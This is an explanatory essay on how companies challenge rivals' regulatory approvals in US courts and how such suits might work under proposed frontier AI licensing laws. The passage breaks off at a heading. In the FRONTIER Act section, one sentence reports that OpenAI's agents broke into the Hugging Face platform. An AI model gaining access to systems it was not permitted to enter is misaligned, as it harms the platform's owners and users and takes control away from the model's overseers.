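# When AI companies sue over their rivals' licences: competitor challenges to regulatory approvals and what they would do to AI safety review

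## How a company challenges an approval given to its rival

Many products and services cannot go on sale in the United States without a federal agency's approval, which may take the form of a licence. The Food and Drug Administration decides on new drugs, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on radio stations and satellites, and other agencies on gas pipelines, foreign airlines and futures contracts. When a newcomer seeks approval, the companies already in the market often have the strongest reason to object. They can bring a competitor challenge by opposing the application while the agency is considering it or, if that fails, by asking a federal court to cancel the approval.

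No US law yet requires a company to get a safety licence before it releases a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems. If Congress passed such a law, a developer's competitors would probably read its approvals more closely than anyone else. They might catch mistakes that the agency missed, or they might only slow the agency down or use the courts to hold one another back. Companies in older regulated industries have challenged their rivals' approvals since at least the 1920s. Those cases offer some evidence of what might happen, but interpreting them requires some knowledge of how a challenge works.

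A recent challenge began on May 29, 2026, when the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, approved a bitcoin contract from the exchange Kalshi. The contract is "perpetual", meaning it follows the price of bitcoin and never expires. Three weeks later the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), part of the country's largest futures exchange group, sued the agency. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *CME Sues CFTC Over Approval of Bitcoin Perpetual Futures Contract* (2026), CME argued that a contract with no expiry date is legally a swap, which the agency had no power to approve as a future, and that the agency had repeated Kalshi's own arguments without analysing them. The case was still open on December 4, when an industry group asked the court to side with the agency, as Tupikova reported in *Hyperliquid Group Backs CFTC in CME Suit Over Kalshi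 Perpetuals* (2026).

In a competitor challenge, a company sues the government over its rival's approval, so CME did not sue Kalshi. The judge works from the agency's file, and the plaintiff wants the rival's approval cancelled. The rival usually joins the case to defend it, as an "intervenor". Companies more often sue each other directly. A patent owner can sue a firm that copied its invention. Under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising, a company can sue a rival over misleading claims about its goods. Antitrust law lets a company sue a rival that has, say, conspired to shut it out of a market, and collect three times its losses. In these direct suits, a judge or jury hears witnesses and finds the facts, and the plaintiff may win money. Two companies can be involved in several of these kinds of cases at once, and drug makers routinely are.

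### Objecting before the agency

A company can first object to the agency itself, where the rules on who can object are fairly loose. Depending on the statute, it can send comments, file an informal objection or formally petition the agency to refuse the approval. Even a company that expects to lose has reason to object early, because a court will usually decline to consider an argument that nobody raised with the agency.

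*New World Radio, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002) shows how long this stage can take. New World owned a radio station in Washington. Birach Broadcasting had bought a station in Pocomoke City, Maryland, that had just gone off the air, and wanted to move it into New World's market. In September 1995 New World objected to the renewal of the silent station's licence. FCC staff renewed it in January 1997, after Birach had resumed broadcasting. New World asked the staff to reconsider, then asked the commissioners to overrule the staff, and the commissioners refused in February 2001. A week later New World appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency decisions. The court dismissed the case in July 2002, almost seven years after the objection, without deciding whether the renewal had been lawful.

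Congress can limit which companies may object to a rival's approval. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 generally barred a trucking company from protesting a rival's application for a new certificate unless it could serve the same traffic and had carried or sought some of it in the previous twelve months. Even when an agency hears a company's objection, taking part in the proceeding does not by itself give the company a right to sue.

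Objections can change an approval without stopping it. In December 2013 Norwegian Air International, an airline based in Ireland, applied for a permit to fly to the United States. Pilots' and flight attendants' unions objected that it had set up in Ireland to escape Norwegian labour law. The Department of Transportation consulted the State Department, the Justice Department and the European Commission, and granted the permit three years after the application. By then Norwegian had volunteered changes to its hiring practices, which the department said it had taken into account. The unions sued, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against them in *Air Line Pilots Association, International v. Chao* (2018), so whatever they gained came from the department's review.

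Once the agency has made its final decision, the competitor can challenge it in court. Some statutes send the case straight to an appeals court, as the Communications Act does for broadcast licences. Where no statute names a court, the competitor starts in a federal district court, as CME did, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them.

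### How lost business became a ticket to court

Judges read Article III of the Constitution as limiting federal courts to real disputes. To have standing to sue, a plaintiff must show an injury that has happened or is imminent, that the agency's decision caused it, and that a ruling would probably remedy it. An applicant whose licence the agency has refused easily meets this test. A competitor's injury from a rival's licence is that customers may prefer the rival. For a long time, courts did not count this as a legal injury, since nobody has a right to be free of lawful competition.

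The turning point for licensing was the Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940). In 1936 a newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa, applied to build a radio station there. Sanders Brothers already ran one across the Mississippi, in East Dubuque, Illinois, and wanted to move it into the city. It told the FCC that Dubuque had too little advertising and too little talent for another station. It offered evidence that its station was losing money and that more than half of the advertisers the newspaper was counting on had already advertised with Sanders Brothers. An FCC examiner recommended refusing the newspaper, but the FCC licensed both stations. An appeals court then set the newspaper's permit aside because the agency had made no finding about the harm to Sanders Brothers.

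The Supreme Court disagreed with the appeals court and held that the FCC did not have to weigh harm to the incumbent as a separate factor. Congress had passed the Communications Act to protect listeners, and it had left broadcasters to "survive or succumb" by their programmes. If an incumbent's losses were reason enough to refuse a licence, the Court wrote, the FCC would be granting monopolies. Competition could still matter where it hurt the public, for example if both stations would fail and leave the town with no station.

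The FCC argued that Sanders Brothers could not appeal because it had no right to protection from competition. The Court disagreed. The Act let any person "aggrieved" by the grant of a licence appeal, and that provision would mean very little if it excluded competitors. Congress might have reasoned that only a company facing financial loss would have enough at stake to bring the agency's legal errors to a court's attention. Sanders Brothers could therefore appeal and raise any relevant question of law, but it lost because its only real complaint was that the FCC had ignored its finances.

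Courts still distinguish between the reason a company may sue and the arguments it may win with. If the same rule applied to AI, the prospect of losing customers to a rival would allow a developer to sue, but to overturn the rival's licence it would have to show that the regulator had broken the licensing law. Most of the disagreement is about whether such lawsuits would serve the public, by having well-funded companies check the regulator's work, or help incumbents block competitors.

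Sanders Brothers relied on a special appeal provision, and many agency decisions are not covered by one. In *Hardin v. Kentucky Utilities* (1968), a private power company sued over the expansion of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power producer. Congress had drawn a boundary around TVA's territory, largely to protect private utilities from its competition, and TVA's board had decided that all of Claiborne County, Tennessee, lay inside. The Supreme Court let the company sue because the boundary was meant to protect companies like it, but upheld the board's decision. Under the principle the Court applied, which it traced to a 1924 railway case, an injured competitor may enforce a provision that Congress wrote to protect competitors.

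That left out companies with no such provision to rely on. Two years later, the Supreme Court let many of them sue in *Data Processing Service v. Camp* (1970). Firms that sold computing services had challenged a ruling by the national bank regulator that allowed banks to sell the same services. The firms could show that they might lose profits, and that one bank was already preparing to serve two of their clients. Under the Court's two-part test, a plaintiff must have suffered "injury in fact", and the interest it wants to protect must be "arguably" within the zone of interests that the statute protects or regulates. Travel agents and investment companies soon used the same reasoning against other rulings that let banks into their markets.

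Since the 1980s, courts have treated that test as settling who can get a remedy under the Administrative Procedure Act. The legal scholar Caleb Nelson argues in *"Standing" and Remedial Rights in Administrative Law* (2019) that this is a misreading. In his account, the test was meant only as an early screen to throw out hopeless suits. A plaintiff who passed it could still lose, even against an agency acting unlawfully, if the statute did not protect its interest. Nelson finds that lower courts began to blur the screen with the question of who is entitled to a remedy around 1980, and that the Supreme Court has never deliberately merged the two. If the Supreme Court adopted his reading, competitors would be among the plaintiffs with the most to lose, since many of them sue under statutes that Congress wrote to benefit others.

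### How certain the loss must be

A company can challenge a rival's approval before it loses any customers. Under the usual statement of the rule, from the D.C. Circuit's *El Paso Natural Gas Co. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1995), a competitor can sue as soon as an agency authorises allegedly illegal transactions that will "almost surely" cost it business. El Paso, a pipeline company, could not meet that standard. The federal energy regulator had ruled that two California gas distributors did not need a federal construction certificate to extend their network into Mexico. El Paso said it might one day compete with them there, but the previous year it had withdrawn its own application to serve the area, so the court called the competition speculative.

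The judges also saw a second problem. El Paso did not dispute that the distributors were entitled to serve the Mexican customers. It objected that California would regulate the distributors while the federal government regulated El Paso, but its lawyer had conceded that California's rules might turn out to be more favourable to El Paso. A company that complains that its rival is regulated more lightly needs evidence of this.

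New World Radio's challenge failed earlier, for lack of standing. Birach's renewed licence was for Pocomoke City, a town outside New World's market, and Birach still needed permission to move. The majority held that only a "direct and current competitor" has standing, and that a first step towards future competition does not yet injure anyone. New World could return to court once the FCC approved the move. Judge Randolph, dissenting, found this unrealistic and thought the injury plainly imminent, because Birach had been trying to get into Washington for almost ten years and had left the station silent for nearly four of them. Randolph would still have upheld the renewal. In a later case about stem-cell research grants, *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2010), the D.C. Circuit stated the requirement a little less strictly, as an actual or imminent increase in competition.

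Staged approval carries over most directly to AI. If an AI law required one licence to train a very large model and another to release it, a court might well find that a rival suing over the training licence had lost no customers yet. By the time the agency decided on release, it could already have settled many of the safety questions.

A company that already competes with the licence holder can establish standing much more easily. In *B.J. McAdams, Inc. v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1983), a trucking company challenged the expansion of a rival's territory, including permission to serve Hawaii, where McAdams itself could not operate. The D.C. Circuit let it contest the Hawaii part too, reasoning that a rival who can serve more places is a stronger competitor everywhere. Workers can also have standing, as the unions in the Norwegian case did because the new airline threatened their members'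 jobs and wages. Frontier AI developers sell similar products to many of the same customers, so most of them would probably be closer to McAdams's position than to El Paso's.

An agency can dispute a challenger's claim of injury even when the challenger is obviously a rival of the approved company. The Block's *'Much ado about nothing'* (2026) reported the CFTC's position that CME is free to list the same contract, so any injury is self-inflicted.

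### The zone of interests

A company injured by a rival's approval can challenge it only if its interest is among those protected or regulated by the statute it relies on. Congress need not have had the company specifically in mind. In Nelson's example from 2012, a man who did not want a casino near his home could challenge the government's acquisition of land for a Native American tribe, although the statute he invoked was about tribal land and did not mention neighbours. The Supreme Court has repeated that the requirement is not "especially demanding".

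Some plaintiffs still fail the zone-of-interests test. In a 1987 case about banks offering brokerage services, the Supreme Court described the central question as whether Congress meant to rely on that class of plaintiff to challenge agencies that disregard the law. In 1991, postal workers' unions failed the test when they challenged a decision to let private couriers carry certain international mail. Although the workers' jobs were at risk, the Supreme Court held that Congress had created the postal monopoly to fund an affordable service for the whole country, not to protect postal employment.

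The clearest example involving a competitor is the D.C. Circuit's *Liquid Carbonic Industries Corp. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1994). Liquid Carbonic sold industrial gases. The Commission had certified three power plants under a law that rewards efficient use of fuel, and those plants planned to use their waste heat to make liquid carbon dioxide. Liquid Carbonic argued that the process made no economic sense without the law's subsidy. The court had no doubt that three new competitors would injure the company, but it dismissed the case because the energy statute did not entitle a seller of carbon dioxide to bring that complaint.

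Since 2014 the Supreme Court has treated whether a plaintiff falls within a statute's zone of interests as a question about what that statute means, so the answer depends largely on how Congress drafts it. A competitor would have difficulty suing under a safety law, because Congress would write the law to protect the public from dangerous products and the company would be suing to protect its sales. The D.C. Circuit ruled against competitors in roughly that position in Envirocare (1999), which concerned nuclear waste, and Viasat (2022), which concerned satellites.

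### What the court looks at

The court judges the agency's decision rather than the rival's product. It normally considers only the administrative record, which consists of the documents the agency had when it decided, including the application, comments, test results and staff analyses. Agencies sometimes resist handing over parts of this record. In the CME case, a federal judge ruled that the CFTC could not withhold records discussing Kalshi's approval, according to Law360's *CFTC Can't Withhold Records In Chicago Exchange's Perps Suit*. The agency must also defend the decision on the reasons it gave at the time and cannot add new ones in court.

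Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court cancels an agency decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". A competitor can show this in a few ways.

A challenger can argue that the agency misread the law. The unions' main argument against Norwegian's permit was that the Department of Transportation had to find that the new service was in the public interest. But the statute allowed a permit if the airline qualified under an international agreement *or* the service was in the public interest, and the court refused to read "or" as "and".

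A company can challenge an approval on the ground that the agency gave no sound reason for it. McAdams won its point about Hawaii this way. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then licensed truckers, told the court that it routinely assumed any company fit to serve the mainland was also fit to serve Hawaii. Neither of its decisions had mentioned such a policy, and the judges wondered whether the agency had come up with it for the lawsuit. They also could not see how the policy made sense, since more than two thousand miles of ocean separate San Francisco from Hawaii.

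A company can also argue that the agency ignored something important in its own file. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which insurance companies brought after the government dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The regulator had concluded that the automatic belts would do little good because drivers could detach them, but it had never explained why it did not simply require airbags. The Supreme Court sent the decision back to the agency.

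A court hearing such a challenge would not repeat the safety assessment. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a dispute over nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science must generally be "at their most deferential". An AI regulator's estimate of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon would be such a prediction. A court could ask whether the regulator ran the tests that the statute required and whether it dealt with a report in its file showing that the safeguards had failed, but it would not decide for itself whether the remaining risk was too high. A rival's best arguments would therefore tend to be about procedure and statutory wording, even if its real concern was the model itself.

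The court in McAdams also limited the issues a rival can raise. The trucking company had accused its competitor of conspiring to get undeserved operating rights and questioned whether it was fit to hold even its original certificate. Congress had told the agency to decide such applications within 120 days. The court held that the agency could leave the broader accusations for a separate proceeding, because carriers could otherwise stall any expansion by a competitor with sweeping charges of unfitness.

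### What Loper Bright changed

Until 2024, a competitor who claimed that an agency had misread its statute was at a disadvantage if the statute was ambiguous, because *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required courts to accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case that fishing companies brought over a rule making them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. Judges must now work out the best reading themselves. They may give weight to the agency's view if they find it persuasive, but they no longer have to accept a reasonable reading just because the statute is ambiguous.

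The change is narrower than it sometimes sounds. Courts still defer to agencies on facts and on policy choices that Congress left to them. Congress can also let an agency define a term, or use a flexible word such as "reasonable", and the court then mainly checks that the agency stayed within the power it was given and reasoned sensibly. The Norwegian case would very likely come out the same way today, because the judges thought the text was clear and did not need to defer to the agency.

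The loss of judicial deference to agencies matters most when the whole dispute is about a definition. For example, the CFTC can no longer win a dispute over whether a contract without an expiry date is a future or a swap just by showing that its answer was permissible. The same would be true of an AI statute that required a licence for models above some level of capability, or for "substantial modifications" of a licensed model, without saying who decides what those terms mean. A rival could ask a judge to interpret them without deferring to the agency, and if the rival won, that interpretation would bind the agency in later cases too.

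### What a winning challenger gets

Lawsuits take one or more years, and the newcomer can normally start selling in the meantime. To prevent that, a challenger has to ask for a stay or a preliminary injunction, an early order that suspends the approval or halts the activity until the court rules. The judge considers how likely the challenger is to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair, how the order would affect others, and the public interest. A strong legal argument is not always enough. In November 2026 a judge thought an industry group was likely to win its claim that the CFTC could not approve perpetual contracts on single stocks, but still refused to halt trading, as Tupikova reported in *Kalshi Stock Perpetuals Face Suit as Judge Doubts CFTC Authority* (2026).

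Agencies also ask for stays. When the CFTC blocked Kalshi's contracts on US elections, Kalshi sued as a rejected applicant and won. The agency asked the appeals court to suspend the ruling, but the court refused and the market opened, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Place Your Bets for Now*.

If the challenge succeeds, the court ordinarily cancels the approval, a remedy called vacatur. It can also cancel only the faulty part, as it did when it struck out Hawaii and left the rest of the trucking certificate in force. Or it can send the decision back to the agency to fix while the approval stays in force, which is called remand without vacatur. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit said that the choice depends on how serious the agency's error is and how much disruption cancellation would cause. Under that test, approval of an AI model that businesses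 already depended on would be harder to cancel than approval of one not yet released, even if the agency had made the same error in both reviews.

If a court cancels an approval because the agency left out an explanation, the agency can write one and approve the product again, so the challenger has delayed the product by some months. If the court instead holds that the statute forbids the approval, the newcomer has to change its product, apply under a different provision or persuade Congress to change the law.

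## What a rival could challenge in AI regulation now and under the proposals

As of December 2026, the United States has no approval of AI models for a competitor to challenge. Three states regulate frontier developers, but none decides whether a model may go on sale. Some federal proposals would introduce such approvals, but the most detailed bill in Congress would license the organisations that inspect AI developers rather than the models.

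### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states also require system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also starts in 2027. From 2028 it adds a yearly independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

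Developers comply with these laws by publishing and reporting, not by applying for permission, so the state never makes a decision that a rival could ask a court to cancel. The Illinois audit comes closest to an approval, but an outside auditor carries it out, and the developer can release a model without a favourable result.

A competitor could still compare a rival's published framework with what the rival does and report any differences to the state attorney general. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the competitor would have no say in what happened next. It might also sue the rival under the Lanham Act for misleading customers about safety, but it would have to persuade a judge that a document published to satisfy a regulator counts as advertising.

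In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the three state laws into federal law and barring the states from adding their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that evaluates frontier models. Copying the state laws into federal law would not by itself give rivals anything to challenge.

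### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its requirements increase with the size of the developer.

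The largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private evaluator licensed by the Department of Commerce. The requirement would apply to companies that in the past three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. At least every six months, the evaluator would report on whether the developer's precautions kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The developer could release a model without waiting for the report.

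If the department licensed a lenient evaluator, a competing evaluator could sue over the lost business, much as CME sued over Kalshi's contract. An AI developer would find it harder to sue, because it would have to argue that the evaluator would go easy on a rival, that the rival would therefore release its models sooner or more cheaply, and that customers would then switch. The D.C. Circuit rejected El Paso's case because it relied on a prediction simpler than this one.

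Developers would also have to register. A company with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement would name the company, its owners and its contacts. Officials could not reject it on the ground that a model looks dangerous, so registration would not be a safety approval.

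The government's strongest power would be the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could use it to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. One of the listed ways is help with a biological weapon.

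A provisional order could last up to 45 days, during which the developer could ask for a hearing. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one existed, except on constitutional claims. Any suit would go to the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days and apply the usual "arbitrary, capricious" test.

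Most suits under this clause would come from developers trying to lift an order, but a competitor might sue when the Secretary ended one. The Secretary would have to rescind an order once its stated conditions were met or the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and publish the reasons. Rescission is the nearest thing in the bill to an approval, because it would put a suspended model back on the market. A rival that had picked up the model's customers during the suspension could expect to lose some of them.

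The bill does not settle whether that rival could sue, because its court review clause does not list who may bring a case. A neighbouring clause does give a developer the right to sue if an agency tries to restrict its model without following the emergency procedure. For the rival, a court would probably turn to the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers people "adversely affected or aggrieved" by an agency's decision. The rival would then have to show that its interest fell within the zone of interests protected by a law meant to prevent catastrophes.

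A rival that wanted the Secretary to issue an order against a competitor would be in a worse position. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs that states used for lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. The FRONTIER Act says the Secretary "may" issue an order, which gives a challenger little basis for overcoming that presumption.

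Competitors would have more influence at an earlier stage. The Commerce Department would have to set up a confidential channel through which frontier developers and members of the public could report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. Officials would have to review every report from a frontier developer, but could choose whether to review the public's reports. The provision doesn't limit developers to reporting incidents involving their own models, so as drafted, a developer could report a rival's incident and oblige the government to review it. For most violations, though, only the federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general could sue developers.

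The bill would also block most new state approval requirements. States could not impose new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including any requirement related to catastrophic risk that makes certification, registration "or other approval" a condition of developing or releasing a model.

In late August the bill was still waiting for a committee to amend it and vote on it (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the committee to add language on containing models and vote in September. By mid-September no vote on AI regulation was expected soon (St. George 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Parekh 2026, in the newsletter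 *AI: Reset to Zero*). Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Other federal proposals

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, at first looks more like a licence. It would forbid anyone to release a system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless the developer took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The developer would have to give the department its code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

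Under the bill, a developer could release a model that did badly in the tests. The department would give the company a report on the risks, but a poor result would have no legal consequence. The bill contains no clause on court review and creates no approval for a court to review. It might lead to approvals later, since the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee in September 2025, and Congress has not enacted it.

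The bill also limits a rival's ability to challenge its definitions. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but the change would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official issue regulations raising its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If a higher threshold freed a smaller company from audits, its larger competitors could challenge the regulation, arguing that they still bore costs that the smaller company no longer did.

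The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Sanders and Casar had not released the full text when they announced the bill on September 3, 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They introduced it later that month, and it has not become law.

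The summary does not cover court review, but the plan implies several decisions that companies would fight over. The agency would have to declare its review process ready, which would end the pause for everyone. It would then decide whether each model had passed, and whether a very capable one counted as superintelligence. A finding that a model fell just short of that definition would greatly benefit its developer, so competitors would have strong reason to contest it.

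Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has asked for something closer to product regulation. In June 2026 he compared AI models with cars, aircraft and drugs and wrote that regulators should block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month lists four violations that could let an agency act. Three are a developer's failure to publish its risk reports or evaluations, the use of an evaluator that is not independent or qualified, and an evaluator's lack of time or access. The most serious is a finding, by the developer or the evaluator, that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on. The agency could fine the company, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already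 in use.

Anthropic offers several ways to limit the agency's power, and the choice would affect rivals. Under one, the agency would have to ask a court to impose a penalty, so a rival would have no agency order to challenge. Under another, the agency would have to apply the same standards to all models of equivalent capability, and a developer could contest a penalty through a fast court process. A rival might use the equal-treatment rule to argue that the agency had excused a competitor for something it had punished elsewhere. The framework gives the right to fast review to the penalised developer and does not mention competitors.

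*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, limits on AI that improves AI, and government power to block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Parekh noted that Anthropic has already adopted its own 14-day wait. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had a chilly reception outside the company.

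On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. If the labs judged the safeguards themselves, there would be no agency decision to challenge, and a company that lost out would have to sue its competitors directly, probably under antitrust law. If Congress had an agency judge them, a finding that a lab's safeguards were adequate would in effect be a regulatory approval.

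### Complaints under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not license general-purpose models either, but it gives competitors more formal ways to complain. Any person or company with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on the market. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to open a case.

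The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Act lets "downstream providers", companies that build an AI model into a product, complain to the office about a model's maker. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and why the complainant thinks the maker broke them. The definition includes companies that build their own models into their own products, so read literally it would cover a frontier developer with a chatbot. The Act does not expressly require complainants to be customers of the company they complain about.

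The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk", and such models carry extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and if the Commission agrees, the model is exempt from those duties. A competitor could well want that decision overturned, but EU courts make this difficult. Unless a decision is addressed to it, a company generally has to show that the decision concerns it directly and individually, which is a stricter test than the American one.

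Some uses of AI do require approval before sale. Under the EU AI Act, a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses the Act lists, the company does this check itself. For some biometric systems, and for AI inside products such as many medical devices, an outside organisation called a notified body issues a certificate. The Act requires an appeal procedure against a notified body's decisions, so a competitor has a certificate to object to, although it covers one product and not the general-purpose model underneath.

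National authorities can also let a high-risk system onto the market temporarily before its assessment is complete, for reasons such as public security. They must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified under the Act.

### AI companies that have already sued governments

AI companies have already taken governments to court over AI rules and decisions. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's SB24-205, which requires reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring, housing and lending. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI claimed the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. The Justice Department joined the suit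 on xAI's side two weeks after it was filed. xAI had also sued California in December 2025 over a law on disclosing training data. The trial court refused to suspend that law, and xAI's appeal was pending at the end of April 2026.

In Colorado, the attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. The agreement covered only xAI, so a competitor that had not sued could not rely on it. Companies often worry that a regulator will treat a rival more leniently, and here a rival could have got that treatment by filing a lawsuit.

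Anthropic has also sued over the federal government's decision to designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence contracts. In March 2026, 149 former judges urged the court to rule the designation unlawful, according to MLex's *US judges back Anthropic in challenge to risk designation* (2026). They argued that invoking national security "does not displace the ordinary rules of statutory construction and judicial review". A competitor challenge to an AI licence would probably raise the same question, because the government would likely defend its assessment of weapons risks on national security grounds.

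In these cases, the company that sued was the one the government had burdened, not a competitor. Outside AI law, companies have begun to oppose each other's FCC applications for data centres in orbit.

### What a licence would open to attack

If Congress required a licence for frontier models, rivals could most easily challenge the decision to grant one, as CME challenged Kalshi's contract. They might also object to the licence's conditions. A licence to release a model to a few hundred vetted customers would take less business from rivals than a licence to release it to everyone, so lifting the restriction later could bring a new lawsuit.

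An approval that takes effect by default is harder to challenge, because the agency may not have decided anything. In *Public Citizen v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), the energy regulator's four commissioners split two to two over electricity prices in New England, and the prices took effect automatically. The D.C. Circuit held that it had no agency action to review. Congress changed the law in 2018 so that such a deadlock counts as an order that people can appeal.

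The same problem could come up under several of the AI proposals. If the Secretary of Commerce let an emergency order lapse after 90 days, the model would return to the market without a published reason. Amodei's waiting period might work like the one for large mergers. Companies notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead, but the government has not approved the deal and can still sue to stop it. A rival that thought an AI agency had missed something during a 60-day wait would have no decision to challenge in court unless the statute treated the agency's silence as a decision.

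An exemption can be worth as much to a company as a licence, and a rival might not hear of it. For example, an agency might decide that a model falls below the threshold, or that an update is too small to need a new review. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would normally decide whether it had made a "substantial modification" to a model, using criteria set by the Commerce Department. A competitor could challenge the criteria, but there would usually be no government decision on the individual update for it to challenge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would settle most disputes over such terms in a US statute.

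A finding that a model passed its safety test might not be open to challenge. Courts generally review an agency's final action, meaning one that completes its decision-making and has legal consequences. If a test result was only used in a later licensing decision, a competitor would have to wait for that decision, but if passing the test automatically allowed the release, the result itself could be reviewed. The Administrative Procedure Act applies only to federal agencies. If a private evaluator ran the test, as under the FRONTIER Act, its conclusion would not be a government decision, and a competitor would have to challenge a government decision that relied on it.

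The competitor would also need to know what the test found. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would publish each evaluator's report with trade secrets and security details removed, and the government's versions would be exempt from public records requests. The competitor could therefore learn that the evaluator was satisfied, but not see the evidence needed to show that the evaluator was wrong.

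## The case that suits by rivals would strengthen safety review

Most of the argument for letting rivals sue over AI licences comes from other fields. Judges and social scientists developed it in work on radio stations, coal prices, congressional oversight and electricity, and none of the main works is about AI.

A company whose application an agency has refused nearly always has a reason to sue. When the agency approves something it should have refused, the harm may fall on millions of people, but most of them will never hear of the decision and few could get a court to hear their case. An official who expects a lawsuit after a refusal but not after an approval has a reason to approve doubtful applications. A competitor of the approved company can change that, because it stands to lose customers and so has a motive to sue. It also probably understands the product better than anyone else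 outside the company that made it.

Some AI proposals already have this imbalance. The FRONTIER Act and one version of Anthropic's framework would let a developer contest an order or penalty in court, but neither clearly lets anyone else contest a decision in the developer's favour.

### Whether agencies lean towards approval

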